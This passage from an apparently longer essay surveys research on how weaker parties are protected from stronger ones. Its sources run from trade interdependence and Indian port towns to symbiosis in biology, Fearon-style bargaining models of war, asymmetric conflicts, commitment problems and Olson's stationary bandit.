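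Russett and Oneal (1999), in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications*, answered Barbieri and other critics with data for 1950 to 1992 and concluded that trade still reduced conflict. But merchants avoid countries that seem about to fight, which would make trade and peace go together even if trade did nothing to prevent conflict. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal, Russett and Michael Berbaum used the order of events over several years to separate this effect from trade's effect on conflict, and found that trade did reduce later disputes, especially those in which soldiers died.

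On balance, the evidence suggests that trade discourages fighting, but it is less encouraging for unequal pairs. Barbieri found that trade was most likely to bring peace where each state depended on the other. When a weak state depends on a strong one, the strong state often does not depend on it.

There are also theoretical reasons for doubt. *Globalization and Peace* (Schneider and Barbieri, 1999) reviewed the formal models of the time and reported that the most recent ones predicted that trade would have a negligible effect on conflict, or in one case make it worse. The earlier bargaining example suggests why the effect might be small. The harm the weaker party would suffer in a quarrel lowered its share without causing a quarrel, and lost trade can work the same way. If trade means that a small state would lose 10 more from a break with its large neighbour, the neighbour can raise its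 demands until the small state is as close to refusing as it was before.

Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued in *Investing in the Peace* (2001) that economic ties can promote peace by giving governments a way to show resolve. A government that lets investors flee during a quarrel accepts a loss that a bluffer would avoid, so its rival learns how much it cares without either side moving troops. The three researchers argued that the fear of losing these ties may deter minor contests but will usually fail to prevent disputes. In their data, ties between capital markets contributed to peace separately from trade.

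### Expecting to be cut off

In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that both camps had overlooked states' expectations about future trade. In his theory, a state that depends heavily on trade is peaceful as long as it expects the trade to continue. If it expects its partners to cut it off, the same dependence gives it a reason to attack while it still can.

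Suppose a state gets 10 a year from trade and has a discount factor of 0.9. If it expects the trade to last, the trade is worth 10/(1 − 0.9), or 100. Seizing the supplier's territory would bring a net gain of 40 but end the trade, so the state keeps trading. If it learns that this year's trade will be the last, the trade is worth only 10, and seizure becomes the better choice even though the state needs the goods as much as before.

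Copeland's cases include Japan in 1941. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off the supply that summer after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina. In December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to capture the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. Japan was the more dependent state, and its leaders knew that the United States had a far larger economy, but they attacked anyway. If a stronger party uses all its leverage, the weaker one may have little reason left to keep the peace.

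*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes a form of leverage that doesn't require the two sides to trade with each other. Much of the world's finance and data passes through a few central points, and a government with legal authority over one of them can watch what passes through or shut others out. One of the article's main examples is SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. In 2012, under European law and American pressure, SWIFT disconnected sanctioned Iranian banks, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil. Iran and the United States hardly traded at the time, so a measure based on trade between them would have shown almost no dependence.

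These networks grew because they were useful to everyone who joined. Over time, members closed their alternatives or never built any. Leaving became hard, and by Emerson's account this gave power to whoever controlled the centre.

### Towns where each side had something the other could not take

Comparisons between states combine many kinds of trade. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha 2013) looks more closely at what a vulnerable group must offer to be safe. Being good at business is not enough, since trading minorities have often been victims of violence, including the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe.

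Jha's model has two groups in a town, locals and outsiders, who differ only in that outsiders can more easily make a living elsewhere. Anyone can attack anyone else. If the outsiders sell the same things as the locals, a local who attacks one gains the victim's property and drives out a competitor. If the outsiders supply something the locals lack, driving them away makes it scarcer and more expensive. That gives the locals a reason for restraint, but it fails if they can seize what makes the outsiders useful, such as land, machines or money, or copy it, as they can with many craft skills. The gains also have to be shared, because if the outsiders are so few that they charge high prices and grow rich, their wealth may be worth more to the locals in a bad year than their future services.

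Muslim merchants in the ports of medieval India met all these conditions. From about the eighth to the seventeenth century, the pilgrimage to Mecca supported an enormous textile market that Hindus could not enter. Hindus could copy an overland trade route by dividing it into short stages, but they could not divide a sea crossing this way, and nobody could steal the merchants' network of contacts. Any Muslim, including a recent convert, could join the trade, so merchants competed with one another and local people got better prices. A Muslim cleric who wrote about the Malabar coast in 1528 thought it remarkable that its Hindu chieftains did not oppress Muslims, who were less than a tenth of the population, and he attributed this to the trade Muslims brought.

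Jha then compared riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, long after European ships had ended the Muslim advantage:

| Towns | Number of towns | Share with at least one riot | Average number of riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Towns with a medieval natural harbour that did not become ports | 53 | 17% | 0.93 |
| Other towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 42% | 1.12 |

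The ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, so one would normally expect more violence there. Many of the old ports are small and obscure, and riot records for such towns are patchy, so the raw figures probably exaggerate the difference. Jha therefore used 248 towns with complete data and allowed for geography and political history. The ports still had about a fifth as many riots as other towns, and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have had any.

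Jha used the shape of the medieval coastline to test whether Muslim merchants had simply chosen towns whose people were already tolerant. Inlets gave ships shelter from storms, and 81 per cent of the ports had one, but there is no obvious reason why an inlet would attract peaceable people. Towns that became ports because of their inlets had similarly low levels of violence. Some of the ports later silted up and closed to ships, and they stayed peaceful too, while ports that were active only in modern times showed no such effect. Towns with a Mughal mint, where Hindus and Muslims had competed for the patronage of the rich, had close to twice as many riots.

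The peace lasted long after the need that had created it. After 1950 the ports' advantage shrank, but they still had less than half as many riots as similar towns. Jha attributes this to institutions that people in the ports had built to protect a valuable trade, and which survived. In Surat, the Bohras, a Muslim trading community, still tend to take up lines of business that their Hindu neighbours avoid, and they pay for clinics that serve everyone. Ahmadabad, less than 140 miles away, has a similar proportion of Muslims but grew up around a court, and its religious groups lived behind separate gates that they barred at night. In the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting and more than 324 deaths, while a newspaper described Surat as an oasis of peace. Mutual need can therefore protect a weaker group even after the need has ended, if people have used the time to build institutions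 that remain.

### Noticing the cost

A stronger side may also depend on peace without thinking much about that dependence. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) report a randomised trial of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters in the weeks before the March 2015 election. They gave 1,036 of them either shares or money to invest in shares, worth about $50 or $100, and the other 309 were a control group. Most of the shares were Israeli or Palestinian. Each week participants could trade up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision. The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys, and when they later asked participants what the study was for, only one mentioned the election.

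Parties of the left, which in Israel means mainly those that favour peace negotiations, won 24.8 per cent of the vote in the control group and 30.9 per cent among those offered assets. The right, which was sceptical of negotiations, won 35.8 and 31.2 per cent respectively, though chance could more easily explain this second difference. The sample contained extra centrist voters, who change their minds more readily. When Jha and Shayo adjusted for that, the left's share was 4.3 points higher among those offered assets than in the control group, and the right's was 5.1 points lower.

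Participants became more willing to make concessions and more inclined to think that a settlement would help Israel's economy. A wish to raise the value of their own shares doesn't explain their votes for peace, because the effect was at least as strong among the third of the treated group who had to give up their holdings just before the election. The change in voting intentions was still there a year later.

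Palestinian shares had no greater effect than Israeli ones, although the Israeli shares also did better on the market, which makes the comparison less clear. So there is little sign that the effect came from owning part of the other side's economy. Voters on the stronger side seem to have noticed what the conflict was costing their own country.

### Unequal partners in other species

Biologists call a relationship that benefits two species a mutualism. The partners are often very unequal, and they cannot make promises or appeal to fairness, so these relationships show what need and leverage can do on their own. Mohseni's survey of this research identifies partner choice and sanctions as the mechanisms that keep one partner from exploiting the other, and notes that both require leverage.

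Soybeans sanction bacteria that fail to supply them with nitrogen. The bacteria, called rhizobia, live in nodules, small swellings on the plant's roots. They turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Converting nitrogen takes energy, so a strain that took the food but supplied no nitrogen should spread. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues made ordinary rhizobia behave like such a strain by replacing the air around them with argon and oxygen, which left them no nitrogen to convert. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to single nodules. Bacteria that supplied no nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that did, apparently because the plant cut their oxygen supply.

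The plant responds to what it receives from each nodule, regardless of why a nodule fails. It can do this because it houses many colonies and can starve one without losing the rest. It also needs bacteria less when the soil has plenty of nitrogen, and soybeans grow fewer nodules in such soil.

On coral reefs, the small cleaner wrasse eats parasites off larger fish, some of which could easily eat the cleaner but generally don't. The cleaner would rather eat the larger fish's protective mucus, which harms that fish. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested what stops cleaners from doing this in experiments published in 2005. They offered cleaners plates of prawn and fish flakes, which the cleaners like less than prawn. If a cleaner ate flakes, the plate stayed where it was. If it ate prawn, the experimenters used a lever to move the plate either after the cleaner or away from it. After six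 learning trials, the cleaners had shifted towards eating the flakes.

Client fish on the reef behave much like the plates. Those that live near only one cleaner tend to chase it when it cheats, while those that range more widely swim off to another. Bshary's field observations suggest that cleaners also serve the wide-ranging clients first and make the local ones wait. The local fish need cleaning just as much, but they can't switch to another cleaner.

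Mohseni notes that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other. Nearly all complex cells contain mitochondria, the descendants of bacteria that moved into another cell more than a billion years ago. In 2016, Anna Karnkowska and colleagues described an exception, a single-celled organism of the genus *Monocercomonoides* from the gut of a chinchilla. It lives almost without oxygen and gets its energy in other ways. Its ancestors still needed mitochondria to help make essential clusters of iron and sulphur, until they picked up bacterial genes that let them make the clusters elsewhere in the cell. They then lost their mitochondria, which their lineage had carried for perhaps a billion years.

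Horses lost their place on American farms much faster. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules around 1920, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1920, but tractors could do the work for less. Feeding draught animals had also once taken up roughly a quarter of the country's cropland, which farmers could now use to grow food for sale. Like the cooks in the example, horses were both replaceable and expensive to keep. People kept many of those that remained for sport or company rather than farm work.

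When very unequal partners stay together for a long time, the stronger one is usually in control. Most of the genes mitochondria once had are now in the host cell's nucleus, so mitochondria can't live or reproduce on their own. In domestication, one species gains a large influence over how the other breeds and lives. Biologists judge such arrangements by survival and reproduction, and by that standard the chicken has done better than any wild bird, with more than 20 billion alive at a time. Farmers feed and shelter chickens because people want meat and eggs, but farmers also decide how much space each bird gets and kill most of those raised for meat when they are a few weeks old.

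## When does the cost of fighting restrain the stronger side?

Farmers can treat chickens as they like partly because chickens can't hurt them. A weaker party that can do real damage is safer, even if nobody needs anything from it, because the damage reduces what a stronger party gains by using force.

### What a war is worth

The usual way to work this out comes from Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, whose model of states has since found its way into work on humans and AI systems. Two sides dispute something they could divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. The stronger side wins with probability p and pays a cost of c_S, win or lose. The weaker side wins with probability 1 − p and pays c_W. On average, war is worth:

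p − c_S to the stronger side

1 − p − c_W to the weaker side

The stronger side prefers any share above p − c_S to fighting. The weaker side prefers any share above 1 − p − c_W, which leaves the stronger side less than p + c_W. Both sides therefore prefer any division that gives the stronger side between p − c_S and p + c_W to fighting. The width of this bargaining range, c_S + c_W, is the combined cost they avoid by not fighting.

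Suppose p is 0.8 and each side now holds half. If c_S is 0.1, war is worth 0.7 to the stronger side, which is more than the 0.5 it has, so it can credibly threaten to fight unless it gets at least 0.2 more. If c_S is 0.5, war is worth only 0.3 to the stronger side, so its threat is not credible, and a weaker side that knows this can refuse to give up anything.

The most that the weaker side can hold without giving the other a reason to fight is 1 − p + c_S, its chance of winning plus the cost it can impose:

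| Cost of war to the stronger side | War is worth to it | Most the weaker side can safely hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

These costs are measured as fractions of the prize's value. If someone finds oil under the disputed territory and this makes it five times as valuable, the stronger side's cost of war falls from 0.5 to 0.1, even though just as many soldiers would die. The weaker side can do as much harm as before, but this no longer protects it, because deterrence works only when that harm is large compared with what the stronger side could take.

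Who has to start the war also matters. In another version of Fearon's model, the stronger side occupies some of the territory, and the weaker side must then accept the loss or fight to reverse it. If c_W is 0.1, the weaker side expects only 0.1 from a war, so it will accept any loss that leaves it at least 0.1. The stronger side can therefore take 0.9, even if a war would cost it 0.5, because it doesn't expect the weaker side to fight. To prevent this, the weaker side has to convince the stronger side that it would fight even when it would do better by giving in. One way is to station troops on the frontier with standing orders to fire.

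The model assumes that the sides can divide the prize or that one can compensate the other with something else. Fearon thinks they usually can. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Mafia families have drawn lots for construction contracts. When leaders say that something is indivisible, domestic politics is often what keeps them from dividing it.

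### Guessing wrong

Even if there is always a division that both sides prefer to war, they may still fight for two reasons. The first is the commitment problem, in which the sides can't trust each other to keep to a deal. It is worst when power is shifting, because today's terms may not last. The second is private information, since each side can gain by misleading the other about its strength or determination.

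In Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, the stronger side makes a demand, and the weaker side either accepts it or fights. The weaker side may be tough, with a low cost of fighting, or soft, with a high one, and the stronger side knows only the probability of each. Suppose the stronger side has an 80% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost a tough opponent 5% of the value of the disputed good and a soft one 15%. Demanding 85% of the good is safe, because even a tough opponent would accept. A soft opponent would also accept a demand for 95%, but a tough one would fight.

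Say there is a 30 per cent chance that the opponent is tough. If war costs the stronger side 0.1, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.875 on average. That is slightly better than a certain 0.85, so a perfectly rational government accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. If war costs it 0.2, the larger demand is worth only 0.845, and it makes the safe one. In general it gambles when the chance of meeting a tough opponent is below

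(c_soft − c_tough) / (c_S + c_soft)

The cost of fighting can moderate a stronger side's demands even when that side would win the war. Conversely, Sechser infers that greater military power makes demands bolder and so can make them more likely to fail.

A soft opponent that passes for a tough one keeps 0.15 instead of 0.05, so the two sides can't just talk it over. If the stronger side lowered its demand whenever an opponent claimed to be tough, every opponent would make the claim and nobody would believe it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had expected "some blustering" and took little notice.

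More believable signals involve steps that a bluffer would be unwilling to take, such as mobilising troops or stationing them in an ally's territory. But mobilising is often convincing because it makes war more likely, so an attempt to prevent a misunderstanding can start a war. Sechser adds that a soft opponent that expects further demands may fight over the first one to look tough when the next arrives.

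The sides can also misjudge each other's strength. In one of Fearon's examples, two people are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it. If the odds are even, a fight is worth $30 to each, and many divisions would give both of them more than that. If each is certain of winning, a fight seems worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can give both of them that much.

Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. The Russians thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. It repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians expected it to settle for less and made no real concessions. Japan could hardly correct their estimate. The Russians would have dismissed a claim of strength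 without proof, and showing them a war plan as proof would have helped them defeat Japan.

The Soviet invasion of Finland in 1939 shows how badly both sides can fare when a powerful state misjudges its target. Stalin wanted a naval base, some islands and a new border further from Leningrad. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. By Sechser's figures, the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland eventually gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded. In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser suggests that powerful states are especially prone to this mistake because they underestimate how much a reputation for giving in would harm their targets. They could offset that harm with a smaller demand or a payment, but they don't see the need. *Coercion, Survival, and War* describes another kind of excessive demand, one so severe that accepting it would endanger the target state's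 survival.

Particular wars are still hard to predict. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Erik Gartzke (1999) argues that private information makes war possible but does not determine whether it happens. He compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Risking a disaster

Some weaker parties could do enormous harm, but only by ruining themselves as well, so a threat to do it over a small loss is hard to believe. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a solution to this problem, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A state that would never choose a catastrophic war can still take steps that might lead to one by accident, such as putting its forces on alert and sending them close to the enemy's.

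Suppose each side would lose 100 times the value of the prize in a nuclear war, and the stronger side wants to take another 30 per cent of the prize. If pressing its claim carries a 1 per cent chance of nuclear war, its expected loss is the whole value of the prize, more than it stands to gain, so it does better to stop. The same is true of any risk above 0.3 per cent.

The weaker side runs the same risk. The highest risk each side will tolerate is the value of what it stands to gain or lose in the dispute, divided by its loss if disaster strikes. Suppose that loss is 100 and the disputed part includes the weaker side's capital, which it values at 3. It will then tolerate a risk of 3 per cent, ten times as much as its rival will. The side that cares more has the advantage, and that is often the side defending its home.

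This works only if the danger is real, so sometimes the disaster will happen. Baliga and Sjöström give a pre-nuclear example from the 1750s, when France and Britain both sent expeditions into the Ohio River valley and built forts there to establish their claims. Neither government wanted a war, but decisions by people on the spot led their forces to clash, and then neither side could back down.

The same reasoning is behind a long debate about small nuclear forces. French strategists argued in the 1960s that France needed only enough weapons to destroy a few Soviet cities, because conquering France would not be worth that loss to Moscow. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued more generally in 1981 that a small force deters a large one as long as some of the small force would survive an attack.

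Much depends on whether any warheads would survive a surprise attack. If the attack would destroy each of 20 warheads with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. With 50 warheads it is 92 per cent. But if the attacker can destroy each one with a probability of 99 per cent, the chance for 20 warheads falls to 18 per cent, and an informant who knows where they all are could reduce it to zero. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that accurate missiles and better sensors were making small forces much easier to destroy. Waltz's supporters can answer that an 18 per cent chance of losing a city is still far too high for almost any prize, and that no attacker could be sure of its estimate. That answer seems right in ordinary disputes, but it is weaker if the attacker believes that war is coming anyway.

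Researchers also disagree about whether a larger arsenal helps in a crisis. Matthew Kroenig found in 2013 that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way in crises between nuclear states. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in the same year that nuclear weapons did not make a state's threats more likely to win concessions. The evidence can't settle the matter because there have been few such crises and governments choose which ones to enter.

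Nuclear weapons protect less than their destructive power would suggest. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli-held territory in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982. In both cases only the defender had nuclear weapons, but the attackers bet correctly that it would not use them over a limited loss.

### Fighting harder with less

A party without such weapons has to get its power to hurt from its ordinary resources, and it has fewer of them. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) explains that it may still do well because poorer contenders have a reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. As a result, a conflict often leaves the two sides less unequal than they were.

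In a simple version of the model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, and each side takes a share in proportion to its fighting effort. Suppose the stronger side starts with 80 units of resources and the weaker side with 20. If the weaker side spends a unit on production, it adds 1 to the pool and gets back less than half of that. It gains more by spending the unit on fighting, which increases its share of a pool that the stronger side mostly fills, so the weaker side puts all 20 units into fighting. The stronger side has more to lose from neglecting production, and does best by putting only 24.7 units into fighting.

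The result also depends on how decisive superior force is. The model represents this by raising each side's effort to a power before calculating the shares. A side that makes twice the other's effort gets twice the other's share if the power is 1, and 16 times the other's share if the power is 4.

| Decisiveness | Stronger side's fighting effort | Weaker side's fighting effort | Stronger side ends with | Weaker side ends with |
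|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 30.6 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 41.8 | 7.6 |

In the first case, the stronger side's advantage shrinks from four to one to about five to four. It loses more than half of what it had, while the weaker side ends up richer than it began. The stronger side would do far better to hand over 10 and keep 70 in peace, and the weaker side would prefer that too. In the second case, the advantage grows to more than five to one. Mountains and forests that help a small force survive keep decisiveness low, while open ground and good surveillance raise it.

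The common pool is a strong assumption because it exposes everything the stronger side produces to capture. A rich country that can fight on someone else's land risks much less. The formula for the shares also matters. When shares depend on the ratio of the two efforts, an unarmed side gets nothing against an opponent with a single soldier, so neither side can safely disarm. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) studies a version in which success depends on the difference between the two forces instead. The conflict can then end in peace, submission, insurgency or war, so the weaker side sometimes gives in without fighting.

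### How often the weaker side wins

Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because they have less at stake. The weaker side is fighting to survive, while the stronger side would survive a defeat, so its public or its political elite eventually tires of the losses and forces it to withdraw. North Vietnam, for example, won without being able to conquer the United States. In terms of Fearon's model, the stronger side's cost of fighting is large compared with the prize, even if it is small compared with that side's resources.

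The best-known count of such wars is by Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, a book from 2005. He measured power by multiplying a side's population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure because powerful states usually have commitments elsewhere. He called a war asymmetric if the stronger side was still at least five times as powerful. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about 50 to 1. Of 200 such wars between 1800 and 2003, the weaker side won 28.5 per cent, and its share rose over time:

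| Period | Wars | Weaker side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Some of these victories are modest. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), the article that preceded the book of the same name, counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. That makes sense if the question is whether the stronger side achieves its aims, but it means that a weaker side could "win" just by not losing. Records of many civil and colonial wars are also incomplete.

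Arreguín-Toft accepts that strong states often give up for the political reasons Mack described, but doubts that they always care less than their opponents about the outcome. Britain fought two small Boer republics in South Africa from 1899 to 1902 because it had persuaded itself that the route to India, and so the empire, depended on winning. He thinks strategy matters more. When both sides fought conventionally, or when the stronger side answered guerrillas with brutality against civilians, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the time. When the two sides' approaches differed, as when a conventional army chased guerrillas, the weaker side won 63 per cent of the time. These mismatched wars also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7, which gave the stronger side's public more time to turn against them.

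This explains only part of the trend. Wars with mismatched strategies rose from 6 per cent of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 per cent in the second half of the twentieth. At his average rates of success, that change would have raised the weaker side's share of victories from about 26 to 33 per cent, but it actually rose from 12 to 51. Nationalism, cheap modern rifles and superpower support for insurgents may account for some of the rest.

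Guerrilla war is also a poor protection against a stronger side that doesn't care whom it kills. Fighters who hide and move have to leave their farms and families in the enemy's hands. After the British captured Bloemfontein in 1900, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to go on, and their faith in British civility persuaded them to continue. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died. How much a guerrilla war hurts the stronger side thus depends partly on that side's restraint, which is what the weaker side is trying to secure.

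A more general problem with the figures is that they include only confrontations that became wars, which are not a random sample. Suppose there are 100 confrontations. In 80 of them the weaker side would have a 5 per cent chance of winning and gives in. In the other 20 it has a 30 per cent chance and fights. Weaker sides will then win 30 per cent of the wars that occur, though they would have won only 10 of the 100 confrontations if they had fought them all. Selection can also bias the figures in the other direction. A stronger side may never attack the opponents that could hurt it most, so the figures would omit the cases where deterrence worked best.

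Like Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania faced Soviet demands for bases in the autumn of 1939. They agreed, and the Soviet Union occupied all three the following June. A list of wars includes Finland's but omits these occupations, though they show more clearly what a great power can do to a weak one. They also suggest why some weak states fight against terrible odds. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* argues that for coercion to work, the target must believe not only the threat but also that it will be left alone if it complies. *From Melos to Baghdad* (Allen and Fordham, 2011) considers a simpler reason for refusing, that the weaker state may not believe the threat.

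### Weapons that invite attack

If the weaker side's safety depends on the harm it can do, it has a reason to arm. But the stronger side can't easily tell a deterrent from preparations for an attack, and it may prefer to strike while the weaker side can still do little harm in return. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it began operating. Iraq may have wanted more than deterrence, but Israel might have attacked a purely defensive programme too, since it could not have known the difference. Afterwards Iraq put more effort into a secret weapons programme.

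The danger is greatest when whoever strikes first has a large advantage, because fear can then spread from a few aggressive governments to everyone else. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap. Suppose 5 per cent of governments are certain to attack. The rest would rather not, because attacking costs them between 0 and 10, spread evenly, and each knows only its own cost. Being caught unprepared costs 15. With a 5 per cent chance of being attacked, a government expects to lose 0.75 by waiting, so it will attack if attacking costs it less than that. This raises the chance of an attack to about 12 per cent, which leads governments with costs of up to 1.8 to attack, and so on until every government attacks, though nearly all of them wanted peace. If being caught unprepared costs only 8, the chance of an attack stops rising at about 21 per cent.

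Fearon objects that fear alone is not enough to explain a war. A state that knows its new weapons will provoke an attack has good reason to make a deal instead of building them. If it doesn't know, private information or promises that nobody can rely on must again explain why its rival couldn't tell it. History also suggests that governments seldom attack just to strike first. In 1995 Dan Reiter reported only three such wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

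Whether the stronger side holds back depends partly on the kind of weapon it faces. A few missiles in the open are dangerous to own because an enemy can destroy them in a surprise attack, so the owner has to fire them early or lose them. Missiles on submarines or moving trucks give both sides more time. They are also harder for the other side to count, and a deterrent that the stronger side doesn't know about will not restrain it. The owner may have to give enough evidence of its missiles to be believed, while keeping their location secret.

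## What could make a stronger party's promise believable?

A weaker party that trades its weapons for a promise of safety has only that promise to protect it. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014, and it launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Keeping the warheads might not have prevented this, because Ukraine never had full control of them.

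A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides, but both know that one of them will later gain by breaking it. This harms the stronger party too, because it can't get anything in exchange for promises nobody believes.

### When power is shifting

Fearon showed that this problem can cause a war even between states that know each other's strength and motives perfectly. Suppose two states have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another worth 1 next year. If they fight this year, the winner keeps both. One state is in decline. It has a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year, but only a 0.1 chance next year. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

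War now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3, to the declining state. To keep the peace, the rising state could give it all of this year's prize. But next year the rising state could get 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, by fighting, so it will concede no more than 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state, so it attacks.

The rising state expects only 0.5 from this war. Both states would do better if the rising state could bind itself to hand over all of this year's prize and 0.4 of next year's. The declining state would then get 1.4 and the rising state 0.6. But next year the rising state would get 0.6 by keeping its word and 0.8 by fighting. The declining state can foresee this, so it ignores the offer.

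In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) found a general condition for such wars. Two sides will fight if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows by more than peace would save. Here that amount grows by 0.3, from 0.5 to 0.8, while peace saves only the 0.2 that war would cost. A slower decline would make a deal possible. If the declining state still had a 0.3 chance of winning next year, the rising state would concede up to 0.4, and peace could be worth 1.4 to the declining state. Peace would also be possible if war cost each side 0.2.

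Fearon says the declining state in this example fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, one that a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Even without attacking, Russia could use it to push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might gladly have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to the promise. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, since German leaders hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

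A concession can itself shift power. Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell explains that a state can keep giving ground without a war if each concession weakens it only slightly. A concession that sharply changes the odds of winning, such as a mountain pass, can lead to war.

Civil wars are especially hard to settle for this reason. Baliga and Sjöström describe a weak government that must offer rebels a large and permanent share of the country's wealth to avoid a war. If the rebels expect the government to grow stronger and take it back, they have little reason to accept. Powell cites figures that fit this account. Only 13 of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted three years or more, but 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five. After several years of fighting,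 the two sides usually know each other's strength well, so misjudgment does not explain well why they keep fighting. Barbara Walter reported in 1997 that negotiation had ended 55 per cent of wars between states since 1940 but only 20 per cent of civil wars. She also found that settlements of civil wars nearly always lasted if an outside power guaranteed them.

Peace may be too expensive even when both sides could keep it by staying armed. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states would rather fight if they must spend 20 per cent of their combined resources on deterrence every year and a war would permanently destroy 15 per cent.

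If no outsider will guarantee a deal, the rising side can try to remove its own temptation to break it. Fearon points out that the rising side may gain by giving up some of its new strength. For example, European powers that won territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes let their rivals take some as compensation.

### A ruler who means to stay

For most of recorded history, most people have lived under rulers they could not hold to any promise, yet these rulers seldom took everything. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, found an explanation while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a warlord in early twentieth-century China. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a bandit known as White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them every year and the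 bandits soon moved on.

Olson called a ruler like Feng a stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes all he can carry, so people who expect one produce little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more in the long run by leaving people a reason to work. Suppose a province would produce 100 a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1:

| Tax rate | Output | Ruler collects | Subjects keep |
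|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |

A purely selfish ruler stops raising taxes at 50 per cent. Since he collects half of all output, he will also pay for roads or policing as long as each 1 he spends raises output by at least 2. Olson compared him to a rancher who waters his cattle and protects them from wolves. But his subjects can't count on much, because he still takes as much as he profitably can. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved that a ruling majority takes less than an autocrat, because its members also earn a living in the economy that high taxes would damage.

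The ruler's restraint depends on his patience. If he seized the whole 50 this year, people would expect him to do it again and would produce only 5 a year. By the formula for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, he does better to keep collecting 25 a year if his discount factor is at least (50 − 25)/(50 − 5), or about 0.56. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of another period, so even a patient ruler will turn to plunder if his chance of staying in power each year is below 56 per cent. Olson thought this gave people a selfish reason to wish the king a long life, and to accept his son as heir even if someone else would govern better. But no judge can overrule an autocrat, and any ruler's hold on power may weaken, so his promises are never fully believable.

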